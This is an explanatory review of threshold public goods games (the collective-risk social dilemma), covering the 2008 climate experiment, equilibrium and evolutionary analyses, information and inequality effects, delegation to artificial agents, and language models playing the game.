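# The collective-risk social dilemma: threshold public goods games from climate to AI races

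## What is the collective-risk social dilemma, and how did the first groups play it?

The collective-risk social dilemma is an experimental game in which members of a group pay money into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. If the fund reaches a fixed target, everyone keeps whatever they did not pay in. If it falls short, everyone will probably lose that money. The biologist Manfred Milinski, the climate scientist Jochem Marotzke and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *How well do economic games model collective climate action* (Martin, Timmons and Lunn, 2026) reviewed 165 studies and found that 67 used games of this kind, more than used any other type. Researchers have also built related models of races to develop AI, but it is an open question how much of the original game's logic applies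 to them.

The collective-risk social dilemma is a variant of the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of their own money to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, regardless of who contributed. If six players have 40 euros each and the pot is tripled, a player who contributes one euro gets only 50 cents of it back. Each player therefore earns more by giving nothing, whatever the others do, although all six would leave with 120 euros if everyone gave everything. Keeping one's own money while benefiting from the others' contributions is called free riding.

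Game theorists use the Nash equilibrium to describe where such a situation settles. It is a set of choices, one per player, from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) reports that in the ordinary public goods game, as long as the multiplier lies between 1 and the number of players, the only equilibrium is for everybody to give nothing.

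A target changes this. Payments achieve nothing if the fund falls short, and payments beyond the target are wasted. But a payment can be pivotal, meaning that the group would miss the target without it, and a selfish player has a reason to make a pivotal payment. The players are also trying to avoid a possible loss, whereas in standard public goods games they are trying to create a collective gain, as Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) point out in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*.

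Threshold games existed before 2008, but Milinski and colleagues claimed that theirs was the first to combine four features. Two of the original team restated these in Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke (2017), *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk*: players decide repeatedly before they learn the outcome; they get no refund if the group fails; the effective value of the public good, here preventing dangerous climate change, is unknown; and players risk losing what they have kept for themselves. The third feature fits the climate better than the laboratory, where players know the target, the odds and their own savings, and can work out what success is worth to them.

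### The rules and the payoffs

The 2008 experiment had 180 students in 30 groups of six. Each student started with 40 euros. In each of ten rounds, all six chose anonymously and simultaneously, without talking, to pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a "climate account", and then saw what the others had paid. The group's target was 120 euros, so the fair share was 20 euros each, or 2 euros a round. If the group fell short, a computer lottery decided whether all six lost the money they had kept. The chance of that loss, written r from here on, was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the other ten.

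Write x for what one player pays over the whole game and X for what the group pays. The player's expected earnings are then

- 40 − x, if X is 120 or more;
- (1 − r) × (40 − x), if X is less than 120.

Two simple groups make a useful yardstick. In one, everybody free rides and nobody pays anything. In the other, everybody pays the fair share.

| Loss probability (r) | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays 20 euros |
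|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 euros | 20 euros |
| 50% | 20 euros | 20 euros |
| 10% | 36 euros | 20 euros |

So the group should want to reach the target at 90% but not at 10%. In the middle condition, a player who cares only about average earnings has no reason to prefer a group that reaches the target to one that keeps its money and risks losing it.

### Which outcomes are equilibria

Self-interested players may not reach the outcome that is best for the group. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents playing the same game, derives all the equilibria for any r below 1. Under its Proposition 1, there are two kinds: either nobody pays anything, or the group pays exactly 120 euros and no player pays more than r times the endowment. The second kind exists only when r is at least one half. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*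 (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) had already described essentially the same set.

The proof is short and goes by where the group total ends up.

Suppose it ends below 120. Anyone who paid something would have done better to pay nothing, since the group misses the target either way and the player would have more left to keep if the lottery goes well. The only total below 120 that can last is therefore zero. Zero does last, because one player acting alone can add at most 40 euros, which is nowhere near enough. (At r = 100% this step breaks down. Savings in a failed group are then worthless, so a player gains nothing by withholding.)

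If the total ends above 120 euros, the surplus is at least 2 euros, because all payments are even numbers. Somebody could then have paid 2 euros less at no risk.

The remaining case is a total of exactly 120 euros. A player who contributes more wastes the extra money. A player who contributes less makes the group miss the target, so the best alternative is to contribute nothing and expect (1 − r) × 40 euros. Sticking with a contribution of x leaves the player with 40 − x euros, which is at least as good as long as x is no larger than r × 40. Six such contributions can add up to 120 only if r is at least one half.

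At a loss probability of 90%, the ceiling is 36 euros per player, which allows many equilibria, some of them very unfair. For example, five players can pay 24 euros each while the sixth pays nothing and keeps 40. The five keep only 16 euros each, but that is still more than the 4 euros each could expect after contributing nothing. At 50%, the ceiling is 20 euros, so the equal split is the only way to reach the target in equilibrium. At 10%, the ceiling is 4 euros, so the six players would contribute at most 24 euros in total, far short of the 120-euro target.

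Huynh and colleagues also prove that the set of final totals stays the same when the game is played over ten rounds and each player can react to what the others have done. They do not claim that the strategies behind these totals pass the stricter test of being sensible at every point the game might reach.

They also show why players are tempted to contribute less. Two members of the same group face the same total and the same lottery, so the one who paid less always has higher expected earnings (again for r below certainty). If the group reaches the target, a player who paid one euro less than another ends up with one euro more. Reaching the target can therefore be in everyone's interest, even though each player would rather be one of those who paid less.

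### What the thirty groups did

At a loss probability of 90%, five of the ten groups reached the target, compared with one at 50% and none at 10%. The groups contributed an average of 118.2, 92.2 and 73.0 euros respectively, or about 19.70, 15.40 and 12.20 euros per student.

The five groups that failed at 90% failed narrowly. The average roughly shows the margin. Since the five successful groups paid at least 120 euros each, the other five cannot have averaged more than 116.40. Leahy (2008), in *CLIMATE CHANGE*, a report for the news agency IPS, wrote that the successful groups had only just made it. A near miss is about the worst outcome in this game. If a group stops at 116 euros, its members have expected earnings of about 2 euros each. They would have had expected earnings of 4 euros if they had all paid nothing, and around 20 if someone had paid another 4 euros. Expected earnings fall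 steadily as the group pays more, then jump when it reaches the 120-euro target.

Whether a group reached the target depended a good deal on when its members contributed. In Leahy's account, most players began by giving 2 or even 4 euros a round. Some then stopped, hoping the others would make up the difference, and more players stopped when they saw this. Contributions rose sharply again once groups seemed likely to miss the target, but too late for half of them. Hilbe and colleagues likewise report that at high risk, players tended to delay their contributions until the second half of the game.

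The 10% groups behaved more oddly. A student there who paid nothing had expected earnings of at least 36 euros, whatever the others did. A student who paid more than 4 euros in total would end up with less than 36 even if the group reached the target. Paying more than 4 euros was therefore worse on average than paying nothing, yet the students paid about 12 euros each. Since every one of these groups missed the target, their expected earnings were about 25 euros each, some 11 euros less than if they had paid nothing.

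These groups stopped on average 47 euros short of the 120 needed to guarantee each player 20 euros, so they contributed and still faced the lottery. Caution is a possible motive, since a sufficiently cautious person might well take a certain 20 euros over a 90% chance of 40. Huynh and colleagues calculate that this choice requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion, the usual measure of dislike of gambles, of at least 0.85, which they describe as strong. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, pointed to people's willingness to "gamble for the climate", and Leahy suggests that the briefing on climate change the students received beforehand had moved them. The framing may well matter, but the 2008 experiment had no comparison group that played the same game without the word "climate", so its results can't settle the point.

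### Irrational, or uncoordinated?

Milinski told Leahy that "all groups should have made it" in the 90% condition, and he took the result as evidence that people do not act rationally even to protect their own interest. Nine years later, Hagel and colleagues still called such failures irrational.

A group that ends on 116 euros is not at any equilibrium, since every member could have made a choice that would have paid better. But an equilibrium requires the players' expectations of one another to be correct, and these students had no way to ensure that. They could not talk or make promises, and there were many ways to divide up the 120 euros. A player's best move therefore depended on what the other five were about to do. Tavoni and colleagues see the challenge of this game as coordination. They note that the best move is sometimes to pay 4 euros and rescue what the group has already spent,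 even if this takes the player past the fair share, and sometimes to stop paying because the target is out of reach.

Sensible players can still miss the target. Suppose a 90% group enters the last round 4 euros short, with 116 euros paid in. Four members have 20 euros left and the other two have 22. Each would pay the 4 euros if nobody else were going to, since 16 or 18 euros for certain is far better than a one-in-ten chance of keeping 20 or 22, but each would much prefer that another player paid. They have no way to settle who pays. In one equilibrium of this last round, each of the four pays the 4 euros with a probability of about 29%, and each of the two slightly richer players does so with a probability of about 22%. The group then misses the target about one time in six, in which case all six players will probably lose everything even though none of them made a mistake.

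The late surge in contributions is consistent with either reading. Hilbe and colleagues, who treat the 2008 failures as coordination problems, note that a player who waits may be trying to exploit the others or may be afraid of wasting money on a group that will fail anyway. Both motives produce the same record of zeros followed by fours. The 2008 groups played only once, but Dreber told Leahy that the failed groups could learn to reach the target if they played again. One would expect this if their problem was judging what the others would do.

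The word "irrational" looks too strong for the 90% groups. Any clear evidence of people not maximising their own earnings is in the 10% condition, where no belief about the other players could have made the average contribution profitable. The equilibrium analysis cannot predict which of the many equilibria a group will reach, or how often it will reach none. Milinski and colleagues called for an evolutionary theory of the game, which Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco supplied in 2011.

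### How much thirty groups can show

Each condition had ten groups, and the group is the unit to count because its six members respond to each other. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%. The gap between five successes at 90% and none at 10% is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03), but the gap between five and one is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.14). The average totals are better evidence that people pay more when the risk is higher, because they use the whole amount each group paid, whereas a few euros can decide whether a group succeeds. When Hagel and colleagues repeated the 90% condition, seven of eleven groups succeeded and the average total was 119.8 euros, very close to the first result.

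The players were students, as in most of this literature. Martin and colleagues found that 92 of the studies they reviewed used only students. Milinski thought the result was more worrying because the players were in small groups, knew about the problem, and had clear rules and a clear goal, whereas cooperation tends to fall as groups grow and climate negotiations are far more complicated.

That argument assumes that the real problem is the same game with more players and worse information, though those who made it have been more careful in print. Hagel and colleagues call the 2008 design's sharp boundary, with high risk on one side of the target and none on the other, "clearly unrealistic" for the climate, where they expect the danger to change gradually with effort. They regard such economic experiments, including their own, as a "proof of principle" that isolates the effect of one variable,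 in 2008 the probability of loss, and leaves out most of the natural complexity.

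## When does the risk of a shared loss make cooperation spread?

*Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) uses evolutionary game theory to study the collective-risk dilemma. This approach examines how common each strategy becomes when people copy others who are doing better, so players don't have to work out the best move or predict what the rest of their group will do.

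They simplified the game to make this tractable. Each player has an endowment b and decides once whether to contribute a fixed fraction c of it or nothing. Groups of N players form at random from a large population. A group with at least M contributors is safe. In a group with fewer, every member loses their endowment with probability r. The target is a number of people rather than a sum of money, and there is only one round, so players cannot react to one another.

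If r is greater than c, this one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium in which exactly M players contribute, because each contributor is pivotal and would lose by withdrawing. Santos and Pacheco are therefore too quick to remark that rational players would give nothing because free riders always earn more than contributors in the same group. But the players have no way to sort themselves into M contributors and N − M free riders.

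### The condition for contributing to spread

Write x for the share of contributors in the population, f_C for their average payoff and f_D for the average payoff of free riders. The replicator equation describes how x changes over time:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Contributing spreads when contributors do better on average than non-contributors, and declines when they do worse. The factor x(1 − x) sets the speed. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone behaves alike, because then there is nobody different to copy.

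The payoff difference depends on what the other N − 1 members of a player's group do. If M or more of them contribute, the group is safe anyway and the player's contribution achieves nothing. If fewer than M − 1 contribute, the group misses its target anyway and the contribution again achieves nothing. Only when exactly M − 1 others contribute does the player's choice matter, and it then removes a loss of b that would have happened with probability r. Contributing costs cb in every case. So

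f_C − f_D = b[r × P(x) − c], where P(x) = C(N−1, M−1) x^(M−1) (1−x)^(N−M).

P(x) is the probability of being pivotal, which happens when exactly M − 1 of the others contribute. C(N−1, M−1) is the number of ways to choose those contributors, and the remaining factors give the probability that a particular set of M − 1 contributes and the rest do not. Contributing gives the higher expected payoff when r × P(x) is greater than c, that is, when P(x) exceeds the cost-to-risk ratio c/r.

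The shape of P(x) settles the rest. As long as M lies strictly between 1 and N, the probability of being pivotal is zero when nobody contributes and zero when everybody does. In between it rises to a single peak at x = (M−1)/(N−1) and then falls. If the peak is lower than c/r, contributing never pays and dies out from any starting point. If the peak is higher, P(x) equals c/r at exactly two values of x. Below the lower value, groups with contributors usually fall short, so contributing declines to zero. Between the two values it spreads. Above the upper value, most groups have contributors to spare, free riding pays better, and x falls back. The lower value is the coordination barrier and the upper one is a stable mixture of contributors and free riders. (If the peak only just touches c/r, there is a single mixed equilibrium, and it is unstable.)

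### A worked case

In Santos and Pacheco's main example, groups of six need three contributors, and contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. If a fraction x of the population contributes, a player's contribution is pivotal with probability 10x²(1−x)³. This probability peaks at 0.3456 when x = 0.4, so contributing can raise a player's expected payoff only if the risk of loss, r, is above 0.1/0.3456, or about 0.29.

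At r = 1, the barrier is at about 12% contributors and the stable mixture at about 74%. At r = 0.5, they are at about 20% and 63%. A higher risk thus makes cooperation easier to start and more common once it has started. At the stable mixture for r = 1, about 95% of randomly formed groups reach their target, and contributors and free riders can both expect to keep about 88% of an endowment, compared with nothing if nobody contributed.

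A stricter target raises the share of contributors in the stable mixture but makes that mixture harder to reach. At r = 1 in a group of six, raising M from 2 to 5 moves the stable mixture from 57% to 98% contributors and the barrier from 2% to 43%.

The size of the barrier depends on a simplification in the payoffs. Santos and Pacheco subtract the contribution cb and then also count a disaster as the loss of the whole endowment b, so a contributor in a failed group can lose more than the endowment. In the 2008 game, players risked only the money they had kept. Under that rule, contributors have less at stake when their group fails, and the barrier is lower. In the worked case, it falls from 20% to 13% at r = 0.5 and from 13% to about 4% at r = 0.9, and it disappears at r = 1. The stable mixture moves by only about one percentage point. The two-equilibrium result still holds for any r below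 1, but the published barriers at high risk are too high for the game the students played.

### Getting over the barrier

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out. Santos and Pacheco also studied populations of 50, in which one player at a time may copy another's strategy, with a probability that rises with how much more the other earns. Copying is noisy enough that a player copies somebody who earns 0.1 of an endowment more 62% of the time, and somebody who earns 0.1 less 38% of the time. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random.

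Wherever it starts, such a population spends most of its time at high risk with a majority of contributors, because the barrier is much closer to universal free riding than to the stable mixture. In the worked case at r = 1, the barrier is at about 6 contributors out of 50 and the stable mixture is at about 37. A few mistakes can move the population from universal free riding past the barrier, but about thirty contributors would have to switch to free riding to bring it back.

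Santos and Pacheco conclude that noise makes the barrier irrelevant. This seems right for their small populations, but the result is about long-run averages. A population in the model can fail any number of times, and everybody has a new endowment the next time, so the result offers little reassurance about a disaster that can happen only once.

In a large population, making success more valuable may not be enough to get cooperation started. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds protectors, who contribute and also pay extra to run a protective system, such as a disease surveillance network, that works only if enough people run it. In the paper's main case, the system needs at least two protectors in a group of five, and a stable mixture of protectors and free riders exists only if the system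 cuts the risk by more than about 53%. If it cuts the risk by 70%, protectors make up 45% of the mixture. But a population made up entirely of free riders stays that way even if the protection is perfect, because a lone protector cannot activate the system.

### Many small agreements or one world summit?

Santos and Pacheco found that contributors are most common when groups are small, because one person's contribution is then more likely to decide whether the group reaches the threshold. Suppose that half the group must contribute and that contributing costs a tenth of the endowment. In a large population, the minimum risk at which contributing can raise a player's expected payoff is as follows:

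| Group size (N) | Contributors needed (M) | Highest probability of being pivotal | Minimum r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The peak is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. With more than 64 players, contributing at this cost would not be worthwhile even if the loss were certain. In a group of 200 facing a certain loss, the contribution would have to be less than about 6% of what each player has at stake to be worthwhile.

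Group size matters much less when the number of contributors needed, M, stays fixed. With M = 2, the minimum risk r rises only from 0.23 in groups of four to 0.27 in groups of 48. At a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1, the share of contributors falls from 80% to 7%, but this makes large groups look worse than they are, because two contributors are enough even in a group of 48. The share of groups that reach the target falls only from about 97% to 88%.

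Santos and Pacheco also let groups differ in size. They placed 500 players on a network with a few highly connected hubs and many players with few links, where each player formed a group with their neighbours. At high risk, this variation in group size raised the stable share of contributors and slightly lowered the barrier. Large groups reach a fixed target easily, so the hubs at their centres do well, and when a hub contributes, its neighbours copy it. The effect was weaker when larger groups needed more contributors.

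This advantage may depend on adding up each player's payoffs from all their games, which makes hubs look especially successful. In *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026) averaged the payoffs instead and found that groups succeeded less often on uneven networks than on even ones. Their players also faced an uncertain target, which could have contributed to the different result.

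Santos and Pacheco suggest, based on the results on group size, that agreements between small groups may be preferable to world summits. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014) repeat this suggestion in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, a review of this work, and liken a summit to a single group as large as the whole population.

Each group in the model has its own target and its own loss. A group of four with two contributors is safe even if every other group fails, which is not true of a country or region facing climate change. If 48 players split into twelve such groups, a player can be pivotal up to 44% of the time. If all 48 instead share one loss, which they avoid only if at least 24 of them contribute, a player is pivotal only when exactly 23 of the other 47 contribute. That happens at most 12% of the time, however many separate meetings they hold. Small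 groups do better in the model because each faces a separate danger, and a treaty cannot divide the danger of climate change in that way.

The advice is sounder for local dangers, such as the flooding of a shared river, and Santos and Pacheco mention "region-specific issues" as a possible focus. Small agreements could also be easier to enforce. Pacheco and colleagues modelled institutions that fine free riders once a quarter of the members pay for them. Local institutions, one per group, greatly increased the share of groups that reached their targets, especially at low risk, while a single global institution barely helped. But the groups had four members and the population had 100, so one willing person could set up a local institution, while the global one required 25. Each group also faced its own loss. Supporting the case for small climate agreements would require a model in which many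 groups negotiate separately and then share one outcome.

### Knowing the target

In *Evolutionary escape from the climate dilemma*, a published comment on the review, the economist Alessandro Tavoni (2014) also objected that the promised way out depends on how uncertain the threshold is. Pacheco and colleagues had themselves found that cooperation can collapse when players know only a range in which the threshold lies. Tavoni argued that neither scientists nor politicians agree on a single threshold for dangerous climate change.

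Uncertainty about the target harms cooperation by reducing each player's chance of being pivotal, that is, of supplying exactly the contribution that was missing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues give the example of a group of eight where every target from zero to eight contributors is equally likely. A contribution is then pivotal with a probability of one in nine, whatever the others tend to do. If contributing costs a tenth of the endowment, it raises a player's expected payoff only if r is above 0.9. If the players knew that the target was four, an r of about 0.34 would be enough. Because the probability of being pivotal doesn't depend on how many others contribute, there is also no coordination barrier when the target is uncertain, so above 0.9 contributing spreads from any starting point.

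They then let players pay to learn the target. When the information cost a tenth as much as a contribution, groups reached the target more often at almost every level of risk. When it cost as much as a contribution, they generally did worse than groups without the option. The information is never worth more than a contribution to the player who buys it. If the player would otherwise do best to contribute, it can only save a wasted contribution. If the player would otherwise do best to free ride, it can show when contributing is worthwhile. But the average gain from contributing at those times cannot exceed the average loss from contributing at all other times, or always contributing would have been better than free riding. That loss is at most the cost of a contribution.

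Tavoni described better knowledge of the threshold as another public good, and the 2026 model supports this. When players who bought information about the threshold shared it with their group, cooperation spread at a lower risk of loss, but some players waited for others to buy it.

Players may be unsure of the risk as well. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, drew r at random for each game and let some players pay to observe it before deciding. They used the same group size, target and cost as in the worked case. Compared with a population without observers, groups were more likely to succeed when observers contributed whenever r was above 0.2, but less likely when that threshold was 0.6 or 0.8. Better information about the danger can therefore reduce cooperation if people mainly use it to find out when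 they can get away with giving nothing.

### When players can choose their moment

A one-round model cannot explain why the students in the 2008 experiment delayed so many of their payments. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, simulated the full game, with six players and ten rounds. For each round, a strategy specified a level of the common fund and two payments, one to make if the fund had reached that level and another if it had not. The strategies started out random, and more successful ones left more copies in the next generation, with occasional copying errors.

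At high risk, more than 80% of the simulated groups reached the target. The strategy that came to dominate was to give nothing in the first half of the game and the maximum in every round of the second half. Players who contributed their fair share steadily from the beginning were soon outcompeted.

Waiting is risky, but it lets players commit to paying their fair share and no more. In the 2008 game, if the fund is empty after five rounds, the group can still collect exactly 120 euros, provided all six players pay the maximum of 4 euros in each of the five remaining rounds. No player can then make up for another's shortfall or end up paying more than the fair share of 20 euros. A player who pays early gives the others room to pay less. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen raised the maximum payment per round, the simulated players waited even longer.

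So a group can pay late without free riding or failing, but it then has no margin for error. That matters more for students playing once than for strategies refined over thousands of generations. In the simulations, the success rate fell from 95% to 80%, and then to 50%, as the target became less certain. Hilbe and colleagues compared a similar model with the 2008 data and found that it predicted more delay than the players showed. They suggest that people with more experience of the game might come closer to the predicted pattern.

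Early payments can still help cooperation spread, because they show conditional cooperators, who give if others do, that joining in is worthwhile. In a two-player version at r = 0.8, Hilbe and colleagues found that more than 95% of randomly chosen starting populations learned to reach the target when the game had two rounds, compared with 63% when it had one. Once cooperation is common, players drift towards paying late because late payers are harder to exploit. Extra rounds also helped larger groups, but at the same risk, groups of twelve usually failed in a six-round game in which pairs almost always succeeded.

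The advantage of waiting also depends on a late euro doing as much good as an early one. When Abou Chakra and Traulsen added enough interest to the common fund, most contributions moved to the first half of the game. They later worked with climate researchers on a version in which the loss could strike repeatedly and at uncertain times, and concluded that acting immediately was the best strategy (Abou Chakra, Bumann et al., 2018, *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*).

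## What makes people, or AI agents, reach or miss the target?

In theory, cooperation depends on how likely each player's contribution is to decide whether the group reaches the target, and uncertainty about the target makes this less likely. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at 0.10 euros and ten at 1 euro. Every chip paid each of the ten members 0.05 euros. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost 15 euros. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding. The instructions did not mention the climate.

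If the other nine members buy 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the target by spending 6 euros on 15 chips. Buying none would save only 5.25 euros, because the player would forgo 0.75 euros in returns from those chips, and would trigger the loss of 15 euros. Buying 15 chips is therefore the best choice when the others do the same. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, since nobody can supply 150 chips alone and even a cheap chip returns only half its price to the buyer. Each member is 16.50 euros better off in the first equilibrium than in the second, so the group's problem is to coordinate on the first.

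Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not remove the incentive to contribute when others do. In another condition, the loss could be anything from 10 to 20 euros. Even a 10-euro loss is nearly twice what a player could save by buying nothing, so a player who expects the others to buy 15 chips each should still buy 15.

Uncertainty about the target has a very different effect. In a third condition, the loss was 15 euros but the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Once the group has 100 chips, each extra chip cuts the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 0.15 euros to each member, or 0.20 including the usual return. A chip therefore brings the ten members 2 euros in total, but it costs its buyer 1 euro and brings the buyer only 0.20, so members have the same incentive to free ride as in an ordinary public goods game. The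 only equilibrium is for nobody to buy anything, even though everyone would be 14 euros better off if they all bought 20 chips.

| What the students did not know | Average pledge per student | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Target | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

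Each of the two groups that missed a known target failed because one student bought far fewer chips than promised. When the target was uncertain, students pledged slightly more but bought only about half of what they had pledged. This was still more than the zero chips predicted by the equilibrium. More than a third of students bought exactly ten chips, probably the cheap ones, which benefit the group even if the loss occurs.

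In theory, a little uncertainty about the target need not cause this collapse. If the possible targets had spanned fewer than about 16 chips instead of 100, each chip in the range would have repaid the player who bought it, and the groups would again have faced a coordination problem.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that groups are virtually certain to avoid a known threshold if they can communicate and if avoiding it costs little relative to the loss from crossing it. But every group could make pledges, and every student had played five practice rounds, so the experiment cannot show how much communication contributed.

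### Unequal wealth and announced intentions

Tavoni and colleagues compared groups with and without pledges. Their 240 students played the 2008 game at r = 50%, except that a computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it paid 2 euros a round from every player's account. In unequal groups, it took 4 euros a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" players with 28 euros each and the "rich" ones with 40. In half of the groups, players also made pledges by announcing, after rounds 3 and 7, how much they planned to pay.

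Without announcements, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups reached the target. With announcements, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups did. Overall, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.11). This evidence is too weak to support Tavoni and colleagues' claim that communication increased success "dramatically". The evidence that inequality reduces success is weaker still, with 8 of 20 unequal groups succeeding compared with 12 of 20 equal groups (p ≈ 0.34).

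The experiment is more informative about how unequal groups succeed. If everyone pays 2 euros in each of the seven remaining rounds, a poor player finishes with 14 euros. A poor player's expected payoff is also 14 euros if nobody pays any more, so the poor gain nothing from splitting the remaining cost equally. A rich player finishes with 26 euros instead of an expected 20, so the rich can afford to pay more than half of the remaining cost. If each rich player pays 20 euros and each poor player pays 8, all six finish with 20.

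Successful groups came close to this. Rich and poor players in these groups each contributed about 20 euros over the whole game, including the payments made by the computer. In failed groups, the rich contributed about 13 euros and the poor about 18, of which the computer had taken 12. The difference appeared as early as round 4, the first in which the rich had a choice, when they paid an average of 3.17 euros in groups that later succeeded and 2.06 euros in those that failed. This is only a correlation, since the experimenters did not set how much the rich paid in that round. But an early payment by the rich gives the poor a reason to expect a division that makes contributing worthwhile for them. In a questionnaire after the game, 90% of the poor and 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

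People who play only once may gain more from such early signals than Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulated players, who did best by waiting. Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues repeated the original 90% game with visitors to a fair in Barcelona (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, 2018). All 24 valid groups reached the target, as did all 26 groups with unequal endowments. These groups contributed faster than the fair-share pace from the start, whereas the 2008 groups fell behind it.

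### Choosing an agent to play

Players who see others holding back may stop contributing too. One way to prevent this is to have them settle their whole strategy before the game begins. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people did this by choosing an artificial agent to play all ten rounds for them. The game was otherwise the same as the 2008 one at r = 90%.

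The agents were simple rules, not language models. Participants could choose from five, which they knew only by letters:

- three paid a fixed amount every round: 0, 2 or 4 units;
- a "compensator" paid only if the other five players had paid 10 units or less in the previous round;
- a "reciprocal" agent paid only if the others had paid 10 units or more.

All of the agents stopped paying once the fund reached the target. Thirteen of the 15 groups that used these agents succeeded, compared with eight of 12 groups of people playing for themselves. In eight other groups, the participants set the rules of their own agents, and seven of those groups succeeded.

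Fernández Domingos and colleagues offer two main explanations. An agent works as a commitment device, because its owner cannot give in to the temptation to pay less halfway through. It also limits the effect of the fear of betrayal, which can make people hold back or retaliate when others pay little. In a preprint of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), most participants said they had chosen their agent to help the group succeed.

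Both explanations are plausible, but the effect is uncertain. Across the two kinds of delegation, 20 of 23 groups reached the target, compared with 8 of 12 groups without delegation (p ≈ 0.20). The groups without delegation also came from an earlier experiment.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, did not find higher success with delegation. Its 115 groups of four played online at r = 50%, with a target of 80. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that programmed agents succeeded, compared with 37 of the 44 that played for themselves. Delegating groups did not contribute less on average, but their totals were scattered much more widely around the target. People who played for themselves could see the fund growing and adjust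 their payments to land on 80, while people who had programmed an agent could not step in to correct it.

Commitment therefore stops players from giving up, but also from rescuing the group at the last minute. Which effect matters more may depend on the game. Terrucha and colleagues note that their groups were smaller than those in the 2022 experiment and faced a lower risk, which may have made reactions to selfish play less emotional. Delegation did seem to help after a failure. When the groups unexpectedly played a second time, people whose agents had failed programmed them to contribute more. Groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to contribute less, but there were only seven such groups.

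Mixing people and agents in one group brought no clear benefit. Fernández Domingos and colleagues grouped three people with three agents taken from successful groups, and 11 of the 16 mixed groups reached the target. In the five that failed, 12 of the 15 human players thought people had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

AI can also affect the outcome by advising people who choose their own payments. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play five-round games at r = 80%. A chatbot arguing for higher payments raised the average number of successful rounds from 3.75 to between 4.2 and 4.3, mainly through an effect in the first round. A chatbot arguing for lower payments cut the average to 2.5, or to 2.0 when it tailored its arguments to the player, and this effect lasted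 throughout the game.

### When language models are the players

Huynh and colleagues had five language models play the 2008 game. Six copies of the same model played ten games together at each of eleven loss probabilities from 0 to 100%. Further games with different instructions or other players brought the total to 3,950. The researchers picked production models that companies might plausibly run in large numbers, not the most capable ones. They used versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning. The results may not carry over to stronger models or to other games.

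| Model | Average paid at r = 0 | At r = 10% | At r = 90% | Games that reached the target, all risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 108 of 110 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 110 of 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 77 of 110 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2 of 110 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 110 of 110 |

Every model except Grok contributed about the fair share of 20 units at every positive level of risk. All but GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, when they would lose nothing by missing the target. The students in 2008, by contrast, contributed about 12 euros at 10% risk and 20 euros at 90% risk.

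A model that always contributes 2 units a round will reach the target exactly when it plays with five copies of itself, whatever the risk. A model that calculates whether the target is worth reaching could play the same way when the risk is 90%. Success among copies therefore doesn't show whether a model is responding to the risk. Testing that requires changing the risk and seeing whether the contributions change.

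Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid 2 units a round in almost every case. At 90% risk, this maximizes a group's average earnings. At 10% risk, it leaves each player with 16 units less on average than paying nothing would. Strong caution could still justify those payments, as it could for the 2008 students. But neither caution nor concern for the group can explain paying at zero risk, where the payments help nobody.

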